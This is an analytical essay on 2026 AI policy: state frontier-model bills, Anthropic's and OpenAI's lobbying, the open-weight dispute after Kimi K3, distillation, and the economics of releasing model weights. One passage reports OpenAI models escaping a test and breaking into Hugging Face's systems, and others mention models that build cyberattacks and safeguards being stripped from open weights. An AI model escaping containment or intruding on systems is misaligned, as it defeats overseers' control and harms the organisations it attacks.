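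One requirement is a yearly audit of whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, much as in Illinois. The other would require outside evaluators to assess for themselves, at least once every 120 days, how dangerous the developer's models are, including powerful ones it uses only internally. The evaluators would have access to the most capable models and to unredacted documents, could question the developer, and would state in a published report whether they disagreed with the developer's own assessment of the risk.

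| Law or bill | Who bears the full duties | Outside check | Positions of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | None | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI accepted it after it passed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | Yearly audit of compliance | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour |
| Massachusetts, before amendment | Revenue above $500 million | A commission to study audits | See below |
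| Massachusetts, as amended | Revenue above $500 million | Yearly audit, plus an evaluation of the models' dangers every 120 days | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI and Google opposed to the evaluations |

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* put Google on OpenAI's side of the dispute. On 21 July, OpenAI endorsed a weaker bill, which Axios reported had neither independent testing nor civil penalties. That description doesn't quite match Senate No. 3178, which lets the attorney general seek penalties, so OpenAI may have endorsed another draft.

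Both Senate versions define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains one would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would be exempt from the audits, evaluations and civil penalties. The law would generally not cover a start-up that only adapts someone else's model, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing the company itself has used. The attorney general would review these definitions every year and recommend changes. Without changes, the computing threshold would cover more companies as chips get cheaper.

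The bill doesn't say what compliance would cost. If the audit and evaluations cost a developer $10 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would pay nearly 2% of its revenue. Anthropic would pay less than 0.02%, since its revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Any rivals the rules excluded would therefore probably be companies a little above the threshold, or smaller ones that might hesitate to grow past it. The penalties are also tiny for the leading companies. The maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, which is about 25 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

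OpenAI objected that the evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The evaluations would occupy some of the developer's best staff. But the amendment doesn't make a developer wait for the evaluators before launching a model, and Ryan notes that the state couldn't use their findings to halt development.

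Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes a better case for the company in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He argues that federal experts, who have access to classified systems, should do the highly technical reviews, and that states should pass matching laws until Congress acts. He also warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources at start-ups. This argument is weaker, because a start-up that never trains a frontier model has nothing to comply with. But if OpenAI wanted barriers to competitors above all, it should welcome the patchwork, since a large legal department can handle fifty different laws more easily than a small one.

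Anthropic's position does fairly well on the three tests. The amendment would bind it and exempt small rivals, and the outside evaluations go beyond what California or Illinois law requires. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so requiring every large developer to publish one would be less work for it than for a competitor starting from scratch. It is harder to explain by profit why Anthropic would support letting evaluators contradict it in public shortly before it hoped to sell shares. The amendment would also require the attorney general to arrange public or pooled funding for evaluators if legislators provide the money. A sponsor that wanted its rivals to bear the cost would have a reason to oppose that clause.

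Anthropic has spent money on this campaign, sponsoring *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), a survey of 1,264 registered voters that MassINC Polling Group published on 20 July, days before the Senate voted. Its employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in the state, as Beale (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*. That is a small sum for such a company, and it came from individuals. Tokmakov describes much larger spending by rival networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums), one aligned with each lab. Nationally, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Such figures show that companies care about the rules but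 not which way they are pushing, and in Massachusetts the two leading labs pushed in different directions.

The AI provisions may not become law. The House version of the bill has none, and the two chambers had still not agreed on a text in early December. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) gives the deadline as 5 January 2027, after which the bill lapses.

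### Permission to launch, and a slower frontier

Anthropic's federal proposals would give the government much more power than any of the state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency had been the right demand while the risks were unclear but was no longer enough. He proposed a system patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for its ability to assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control, or speed up AI research in ways that make those dangers worse. The government could block or reverse the launch of a model that presented unacceptable risks. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

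The essay gives no figure for the threshold and mentions no exemption by revenue, so a small company with a very large model would need the same tests as Anthropic. Few small companies could pay for that much computing, and for those that could, the tests would be a minor extra cost unless they delayed the model's release until it was out of date.

A power to block models would probably affect Anthropic early, because it is a frontier company. Kahn mentions that the Trump administration had already temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. A company that asks for such a power knows that officials it has quarrelled with may use it, and Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism. This kind of request is the hardest to explain with the barrier theory, although a company that is confident of passing the tests might still expect to gain from them.

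Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked who should set the pace, since Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

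Whether a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a leader's models are six months ahead of a follower's at the normal speed of progress. If a rule halves only the leader's speed for a year, the follower catches up by the end of that year. If the rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current position, and by then the leader has moved on by the same amount. So a rule that binds only models at the very frontier would erase the leader's advantage, while an industry-wide slowdown would protect it and let all the leading companies spend less on racing each other. Altman's and Musk's approval might therefore mean that the risks worry them too, or that slowing down together would benefit them.

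The essay risked putting off investors, who buy shares in an AI company in the hope of fast growth. But a company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up little until a law or an agreement takes effect. In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. Such steps are better evidence than an essay if they reduced the company's sales and its competitors haven't matched them.

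An agreement between the labs to slow down could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce because customers would face higher prices. Just Security argues that uncertainty about these laws already hampers cooperation on AI security, and that getting official advice can take months.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill on Senator Adam Schiff's website, would exempt companies that share information or coordinate in good faith to reduce AI security risks. Those risks include hidden backdoors, tampered training data, and attempts to reconstruct a model's capabilities. Preventing such reconstruction protects trade secrets as well as the public. The draft dates from July, two months before Amodei's essay, and covers only agreements whose exclusive purpose is security. A general pact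 to train less capable models would be hard to fit within that limit. An exemption wide enough to cover such a pact would need someone other than the labs to check that they weren't also agreeing on prices or dividing up customers.

### What Congress was considering in late 2026

In July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, as well as a voluntary incident-reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three larger proposals that were under discussion by early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

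The proposals differ in what they would require of the labs. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

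A lab's position on liability shows more about its motives than its position on approval does. A leading lab can hope that its rivals will fail an approval process, but under a liability rule the company with the most customers probably faces the most claims. It would be hard to accuse a lab that campaigned for the SAFE AI Act of trying to keep competitors out. OpenAI's support for the liability shield in Illinois suggests that it would rather not campaign for such a law.

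### The charge of capture and the answers to it

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025, about two weeks after California's law passed. He wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he replied that the company would have preferred a federal standard but backed the state law because Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups.

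The text of SB 53 supports Clark more than Sacks in this exchange. The law's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, which few start-ups have. Sacks could still argue that one state law leads to another and that later ones will be stricter. Anthropic has backed progressively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, which gives that argument some support.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei answered that regulation can entrench companies or restrain them, depending on what it contains. He said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and pointed to the exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Sacks replied that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring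 to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that companies would have to wait for their models to be approved, while Chinese developers carried on without such constraints.

A queue is a real danger, and Amodei's proposal would need enough evaluators to avoid one. But Sacks's warning about China weakens his charge of capture. If the rule didn't cover Chinese models, which are often cheaper, and American businesses could switch to them, Anthropic would gain little from an American testing requirement and might lose by it. The two charges are consistent only if the rule also keeps Chinese models out, which is why the treatment of open-weight models became so contentious.

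Kahn defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has food safety rules and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison supports his point that safety rules can be worth their cost, but it is less reassuring about competition, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Losing even one could raise prices for everybody, while losing ten restaurants would barely affect a city with thousands.

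Amodei conceded in the same post that AI tends to concentrate economic power (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He attributed this to the technology, because models improve as developers spend more on computing, and said it would happen with or without regulation. He also supported a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Of all his proposals, this one deserves the most suspicion. The firms that FINRA regulates pay for it and elect some of its governors, though a federal agency supervises it. An AI version with weak supervision would make the leading labs part of their own regulator and let them help write the rules for their future competitors. Karpf's question about whether the industry should police itself applies strongly to this proposal.

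Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Baker, an investor, make the charge of regulatory capture, but they have interests too. An investor in start-ups or in companies that build on cheap models can lose money if safety rules slow them down, and the administration Sacks worked for was trying to stop states from regulating AI. An accusation of capture helps an official in that position because it makes opposing a safety law look like standing up to a big company. Wei and colleagues say more generally that corporate accusations of regulatory capture often seem to serve the accuser, and their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These interests don't make the accusation false, but they are a reason to judge Sacks's claim by what the rule would do and to whom, which is also how he ought to judge Anthropic's.

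## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Rules that would keep Chinese models out of the American market became a real possibility in July 2026. A Chinese company launched a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and officials in Washington discussed restricting such models. Most of the technology industry signed a letter against restrictions, but Anthropic didn't.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

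On 16 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind coding tests at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, put its price at about a third of what the leading American companies charged. Within four days, demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new customers. The company at first sold only access to the model, but was due to publish the weights on 27 July.

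Parts of the Trump administration had tried to restrict Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered several measures the previous year, including putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. Another was an order making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked every proposal, but some of those colleagues had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban.

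An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If true, this is the critics' most direct evidence in the dispute. But the source named no lab, and an "ally" could be an investor acting alone.

In the same week, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's message was milder than the headline suggested. A spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but didn't explain how the framework would treat open ones. Such warnings can help officials who want a ban, even when the company giving them hasn't asked for one.

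### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry's response, a letter calling for open-weight AI models (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. The letter had about 25 signatories at the start, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had signed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, and by 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*).

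In the letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives in full, the companies argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They also argued that open weights stop a few providers from controlling the technology and let more people inspect models to find and fix flaws. They conceded that a developer can't control weights after publishing them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but replied that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to give researchers and start-ups more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

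Most of the signatories had a commercial reason to agree.

| Signatory | What it mainly sells | What cheap open-weight models would do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Increase the number of customers who need chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Cloud computing, among much else | Bring in customers who rent computers to run the models |
| Meta | Advertising | Make AI cheaper for its own products |
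| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in start-ups | Cut the costs of start-ups that build on models |
| DoorDash | Food delivery | Cut the cost of the AI it uses |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Help its cloud business but undercut its models |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Undercut its main product |

*The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm with its own interest in cheap models, makes the same division. The model is the product for a few frontier labs and a cost or an ingredient for everyone else. If a commercial motive discredits Anthropic's position, it also discredits Nvidia's.

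OpenAI was the only signatory that signed against its apparent interest. But the letter committed it to nothing, and refusing would have left it alone with Anthropic while customers accused both of wanting to keep prices high. Anthropic could have protected itself in the same way, also without committing to anything. It lost some goodwill by refusing, which suggests that its leaders either believed what they said about the risks or cared a great deal about the letter's defence of distillation.

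### What Amodei asked for

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights expand access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. Whether that government published the weights would not matter, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would misuse a powerful model. A ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models would address neither fear, because few attackers are legitimate American businesses. In making this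 point, he admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

He asked for three measures instead of a ban. First, he wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on smuggling. He argued that China makes too few chips to overtake American models without these imports. Second, he wanted the government to act against industrial-scale distillation. Third, he wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be safety-tested before release, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities.

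All three measures would probably help Anthropic's business. Chip controls would slow the Chinese companies that undercut its prices, and Nvidia would bear most of the cost. Action against distillation would make Anthropic's models harder to imitate, and mandatory tests would apply to its free competitors. Each measure also has a plausible security purpose, so Amodei's support for them is weak evidence about his motives. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's calls for tighter export controls and its complaints about distillation on the morning of Kimi K3's launch, so the company didn't invent them in response to the model's success.

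Amodei's opposition to a ban is more informative, because a ban would have protected his company most directly. It is still modest evidence, since his two main rivals had just signed the letter, a ban had become less likely, and openly endorsing one would have confirmed what his critics were saying.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Many developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

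On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. According to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, he said Moonshot had used "a sophisticated internal platform" and switched its methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot denied the accusation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on his company's systems.

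Kratsios defended ordinary distillation and objected only to large, covert operations aimed at stealing proprietary technology. The signatories of the July letter similarly defended distillation as a standard technique, accepted that unlawful extraction was a legitimate concern, and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address it. Amodei endorsed that request. The disagreement is over what separates legitimate distillation from unlawful extraction, and who would have to prove that a developer had engaged in the latter.

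Axios found that supporters of open models fear rules against distillation would catch models that companies had developed independently. Whether they would depends on what the rules forbid. A rule against opening accounts under false names or evading access limits covers conduct that a lab can show from its own records. A rule against models that closely resemble someone else's would be much more dangerous to innocent developers, because the web is full of chatbot-written text and a model can pick up another model's habits from ordinary training data.

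Section 1651 of a Senate defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using listed Chinese models and anything "substantially derived" from them, including through distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). This definition is broad. If an American start-up had trained its model partly on a public collection of answers from DeepSeek, one of the listed companies, it might have to show that the model wasn't substantially derived from DeepSeek's. A large lab with careful records could show this more easily, so the rule could become a barrier to entry even though it was aimed at China.

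Sacks accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for claiming a right to train on the world's writing, even when writers object, while forbidding others to train on its models' answers. The charge weakens any claim that Anthropic has been wronged as an owner, but it doesn't affect Amodei's security argument, which is about what a hostile government could build.

Labs can also protect themselves without a new law. In October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit past conversations, which can be used to extract a model's reasoning, and introduced a system to detect bulk copying. Zhou reports that the company estimates these and related measures cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and accepted some lost revenue and disruption to legitimate customers.

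The defences appear to work. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the defences had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, also known as Zhipu (carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The delay supports Amodei's view that distillation had mattered to Chinese progress. It also weakens the case for legislation, and Sacks suggested in October that companies' own defences could make government intervention less urgent.

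### Can the same test apply to open and closed models?

The tests Amodei proposes for all capable models could be much harder for developers of open-weight models to pass, even though the proposal sounds neutral. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, both able to write a serious cyberattack. One company sells access, and its filters and account checks stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to misuse the model. The other publishes the weights. Attackers can strip out the safeguards, so a realistic evaluator has to assume that almost every attempt will succeed. If the evaluator takes safeguards into account, the closed model may pass while the open one fails.

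The evaluator could instead ignore safeguards and judge only what each model is able to do. Open and closed models would then both fail, and closed labs would also lose their best products. This would treat competitors alike but ignore a real difference in safety. A lab could therefore want safeguards counted for the sake of either profit or safety, so its preference doesn't prove anything about its motives.

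Its attitude to the details could be stronger evidence. The letter's signatories pointed out that people can steal or misuse closed models. If a closed lab gets credit for keeping control of its model, the test should verify that control by trying to break through the filters and examining how well the lab protects its weights. A lab that asked for these checks would add to its own costs.

Open-weight developers could pass safety tests by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by releasing only models that remain harmless without safeguards. Amodei mentioned research on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer, and wrote that testing should settle whether they pose a greater risk. But open-weight developers could not fulfil some duties. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends continued testing after launch. If a later test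 finds a new danger, a closed lab can fix its model for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

Amodei's argument against a ban raises another problem for his proposal. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model fails an American test and the government forbids American businesses to use it. Attackers can still download the weights, and the businesses have lost a cheap product. Amodei had just explained why this outcome would protect American AI companies without making anyone much safer. He accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might cooperate to prevent biological attacks. Without its cooperation, a mandatory American test would still cover domestic models, but applying it to foreign ones would mostly protect domestic sellers.

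Exempting open models would leave a serious gap too. An attacker blocked by Anthropic's filters can download a model that has none, so strict rules for closed models alone might do little more than move the misuse elsewhere. In July this gap looked small, at least for cyberattacks. Axios reported that British and American government evaluators had found Kimi K3's cyber skills significantly below those of other frontier models. By September the gap was larger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an unnamed American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The model was comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth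 of computing. The developer behind the finding may compete with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also considered the model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks.

The letter's signatories had some evidence for their claim about defenders. In July, models from OpenAI, a closed lab, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When Hugging Face investigated, closed models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish its security team from attackers. According to Fierce Network, the company then used Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The episode doesn't prove that defenders need published weights, because a closed lab could fix this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model.

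Amodei replied that the danger could be much worse in biology. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. Open access could then help attackers more than defenders, even if it helps defenders more in software. That is a reason to make the test depend on the danger, and to allow the release of any model that passes in every dangerous area, whatever its country of origin.

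Some opponents of regulation reject even rules that spare open models. In July or soon after, the blogger thezvi complained in *AI #179 Part 2* that people were calling one bill an attack on open source even though it would in practice have burdened only closed labs. Such a bill would do little to help those labs exclude competitors. It would also not address the misuse of open models, so safety advocates have to choose between sparing open developers and covering that risk.

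### Uncertainty as a barrier

A government can discourage businesses from using a model without banning it. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, predicted in July that the administration would create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Weber and Renbarger quoted his suggestion that every agency could issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), and wondered whether he expected this or wanted it. Sacks took Ball's comments as a recommendation and called using regulatory uncertainty as a weapon against competitors "completely unacceptable".

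Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. A company expects to save $2 million by using a Chinese model for two years, but replacing it in a hurry would cost $5 million if the government banned it. A 40% chance of a ban cancels the expected saving, so a company that thinks a ban is more likely than that will pay for an American model from the start. The American seller gains a customer even if the ban never comes. Without a ban, officials don't have to show that the model is dangerous, and the company has no rule to challenge in court.

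The chance of a ban was hard to judge that summer. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. By mid-October, it had added none over distillation, according to Zhou. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times report, says that officials had discussed sanctions and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers, but changed course after an outcry from Silicon Valley.

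Uncertainty hurt closed models as well. Anthropic's Fable 5 had become unavailable shortly after its launch, and developers who had built products on it told The Information that they felt burned. Some became more interested in open models, because a government can't easily take away a file that a company already has. Despite the threats, the legal start-up Harvey unveiled a model built on Kimi K3 in August, according to Webull. Sacks is right that uncertainty can work as a barrier to entry, but it doesn't seem to have worked very well here.

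### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had begun it in April, before Kimi K3 existed. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash (which had signed the July letter) and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb had adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer support, where one assistant handled about 80,000 conversations a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb ran the models on American providers' computers, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The companies had chosen the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best.

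The chairmen compared this with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They warned that AI models would be even harder to trace, since a company can adapt and rename one before building it into other products. The comparison has limits, because a business that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China, and the developer can't switch the model off. The model could still contain flaws that ordinary tests miss, and a business that depends on it may have trouble if the developer stops publishing new versions or changes the licence.

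*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations included barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would help OpenAI and Anthropic, and the committees had consulted frontier developers. But the chairmen also called for an American open-weight initiative, because they thought the country lacked a competitive alternative at the price businesses wanted. Such an initiative would create a free domestic competitor for the closed labs, which would be a strange result if those labs had captured the investigation.

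### The law by December 2026

The White House's framework for testing new models remained voluntary and, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), explicitly left open models unrestricted after their release. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A bipartisan bill from October would only have produced federal guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The defence bill with the broad definition of derived models had cleared a Senate committee by mid-October but was not yet law.

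The government did tighten chip controls, the measure Amodei had listed first. A Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foreign data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Thailand, where Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Nvidia servers. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

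Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain from slower Chinese competitors, while Nvidia may lose sales. That alone doesn't show the labs captured the policy. The Commerce Department's announcement, BIS (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and both had security reasons to want it. The rule restricts access to chips, so American businesses could still download and use the Chinese models that were already public.

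## When releasing a model pays, and what withholding one reveals

Anthropic had never published the weights of any of its models when it declined to sign the July letter, as Masnick (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. The investor Bill Gurley thought the reason was commercial, and wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". They do, but they also carry the risks that Amodei describes, so a refusal to publish the newest Claude fits both the commercial explanation and the safety one. Anthropic's old models are a better test, because they have lost most of their commercial value and some were probably never very dangerous.

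### The release inequality

A company's leaders have a reason to release a model if

C + M > R + H

*C* is what the company gains through its other products and its reputation. *M* is the value its leaders put on the public having the model, apart from any benefit to the company. *R* is the rent (profit above what a competitive market would allow) that the company loses, and *H* is the harm the leaders expect. All four are in the same units, such as dollars, and are relative to not releasing the model. For example, if criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little to *H*. It also adds little to *M*, since everyone else can download the existing model too.

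Leaders who care only about money set *M* at zero and count harm only if it would cost the company money, perhaps through lawsuits. They release the model if *C* is greater than *R*. Leaders who care only about the public compare *M* with *H*. Most real leaders presumably give some weight to all four.

Economists studied *C* in software long before companies sold access to chatbots. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) asked why thousands of skilled programmers would write code for free. They doubted that altruism was enough to explain it, since many of the beneficiaries were large corporations. They put more weight on reputation, which helps a programmer get a better job. Companies gain instead through complements, which are products that sell better when another product is cheap. For example, a company can give away a program and charge for helping customers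 use it.

Lerner and Tirole thought a company would be most tempted to open its code if it was too small to compete in the main market, or so far behind the leader that it was about to lose its place there. Netscape published its browser's code in 1998, when Microsoft was taking its users. Their argument counts against the critics' conclusion, because it suggests a struggling lab could have a stronger commercial reason to release its models than a successful one, at least while it still has something else to sell.

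Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, applied similar reasoning to AI. The best young researchers want to show what they can do, so a lab that lets them publish can hire them more easily. A company can also profit from an idea it gives away if it owns an asset the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and gains from it even if other mines copy the technique. For an AI company, that asset might be data centres or a social network.

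Releasing a model hurts the company mainly by creating a free competitor. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, in *Mixed Source*, analyse software companies that open some parts of a product and keep others closed. Opening a part lets users improve it, but makes it harder for the company to charge. An AI lab can make a similar compromise by publishing a small model and selling access to a large one. But it probably gets less help from users than a software company does, because programmers can send back corrected code, while people who fine-tune a model mostly produce altered copies of it.

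*H* includes misuse, and Bostrom added a less direct harm. If labs share their code and discoveries, the race between them may become so close that a lab that takes time over safety loses to one that doesn't. He thought openness about safety techniques and a lab's goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run, but he was much less sure about openness that spreads capabilities. Leaders who accept this argument have a safety reason to protect their trade secrets, even if the model that would reveal them is harmless. If they also think the company's profits pay for safety research, they will count lost rent as a loss to safety and behave almost exactly like leaders who want only profit.

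The inequality leaves out timing, which matters because a release is permanent. Suppose *C* and *M* together are worth 15 and *R* is 8. The release has a one in ten chance of doing harm worth 40, so *H* is 4, and releasing the model now gains 3 on average. If the company waits a year, it will learn whether the model is dangerous, but *C* and *M* will have fallen to 9 and *R* to 2. It then has a nine in ten chance of releasing the model and gaining 7, and otherwise gains nothing, so waiting gains 6.3 on average. A company that expects to exist next year may therefore be right to withhold a model even when the inequality favours releasing it today.

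### What companies have released, and why

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is fairly good evidence that a lab can withhold a model for reasons other than rent. OpenAI announced the model in February but published only a version less than a tenth of its size, because it worried that people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It had no product to protect at the time, though calling the model dangerous brought it a great deal of publicity, which may have been a motive. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, withholding the original prevented very little harm, and OpenAI released it in November.

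All four terms favoured releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, so leaders of either kind would have released them. That January, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong free model, Altman had said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI said it released the models to give more people access to AI and to have them build on American models that reflect democratic values. It gave up little rent, since good free models already existed and it launched the stronger GPT-5 two days later. It also gained a product for customers who wanted to run a model on their own computers and would otherwise have used a competitor's. To estimate the harm, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and found that the model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

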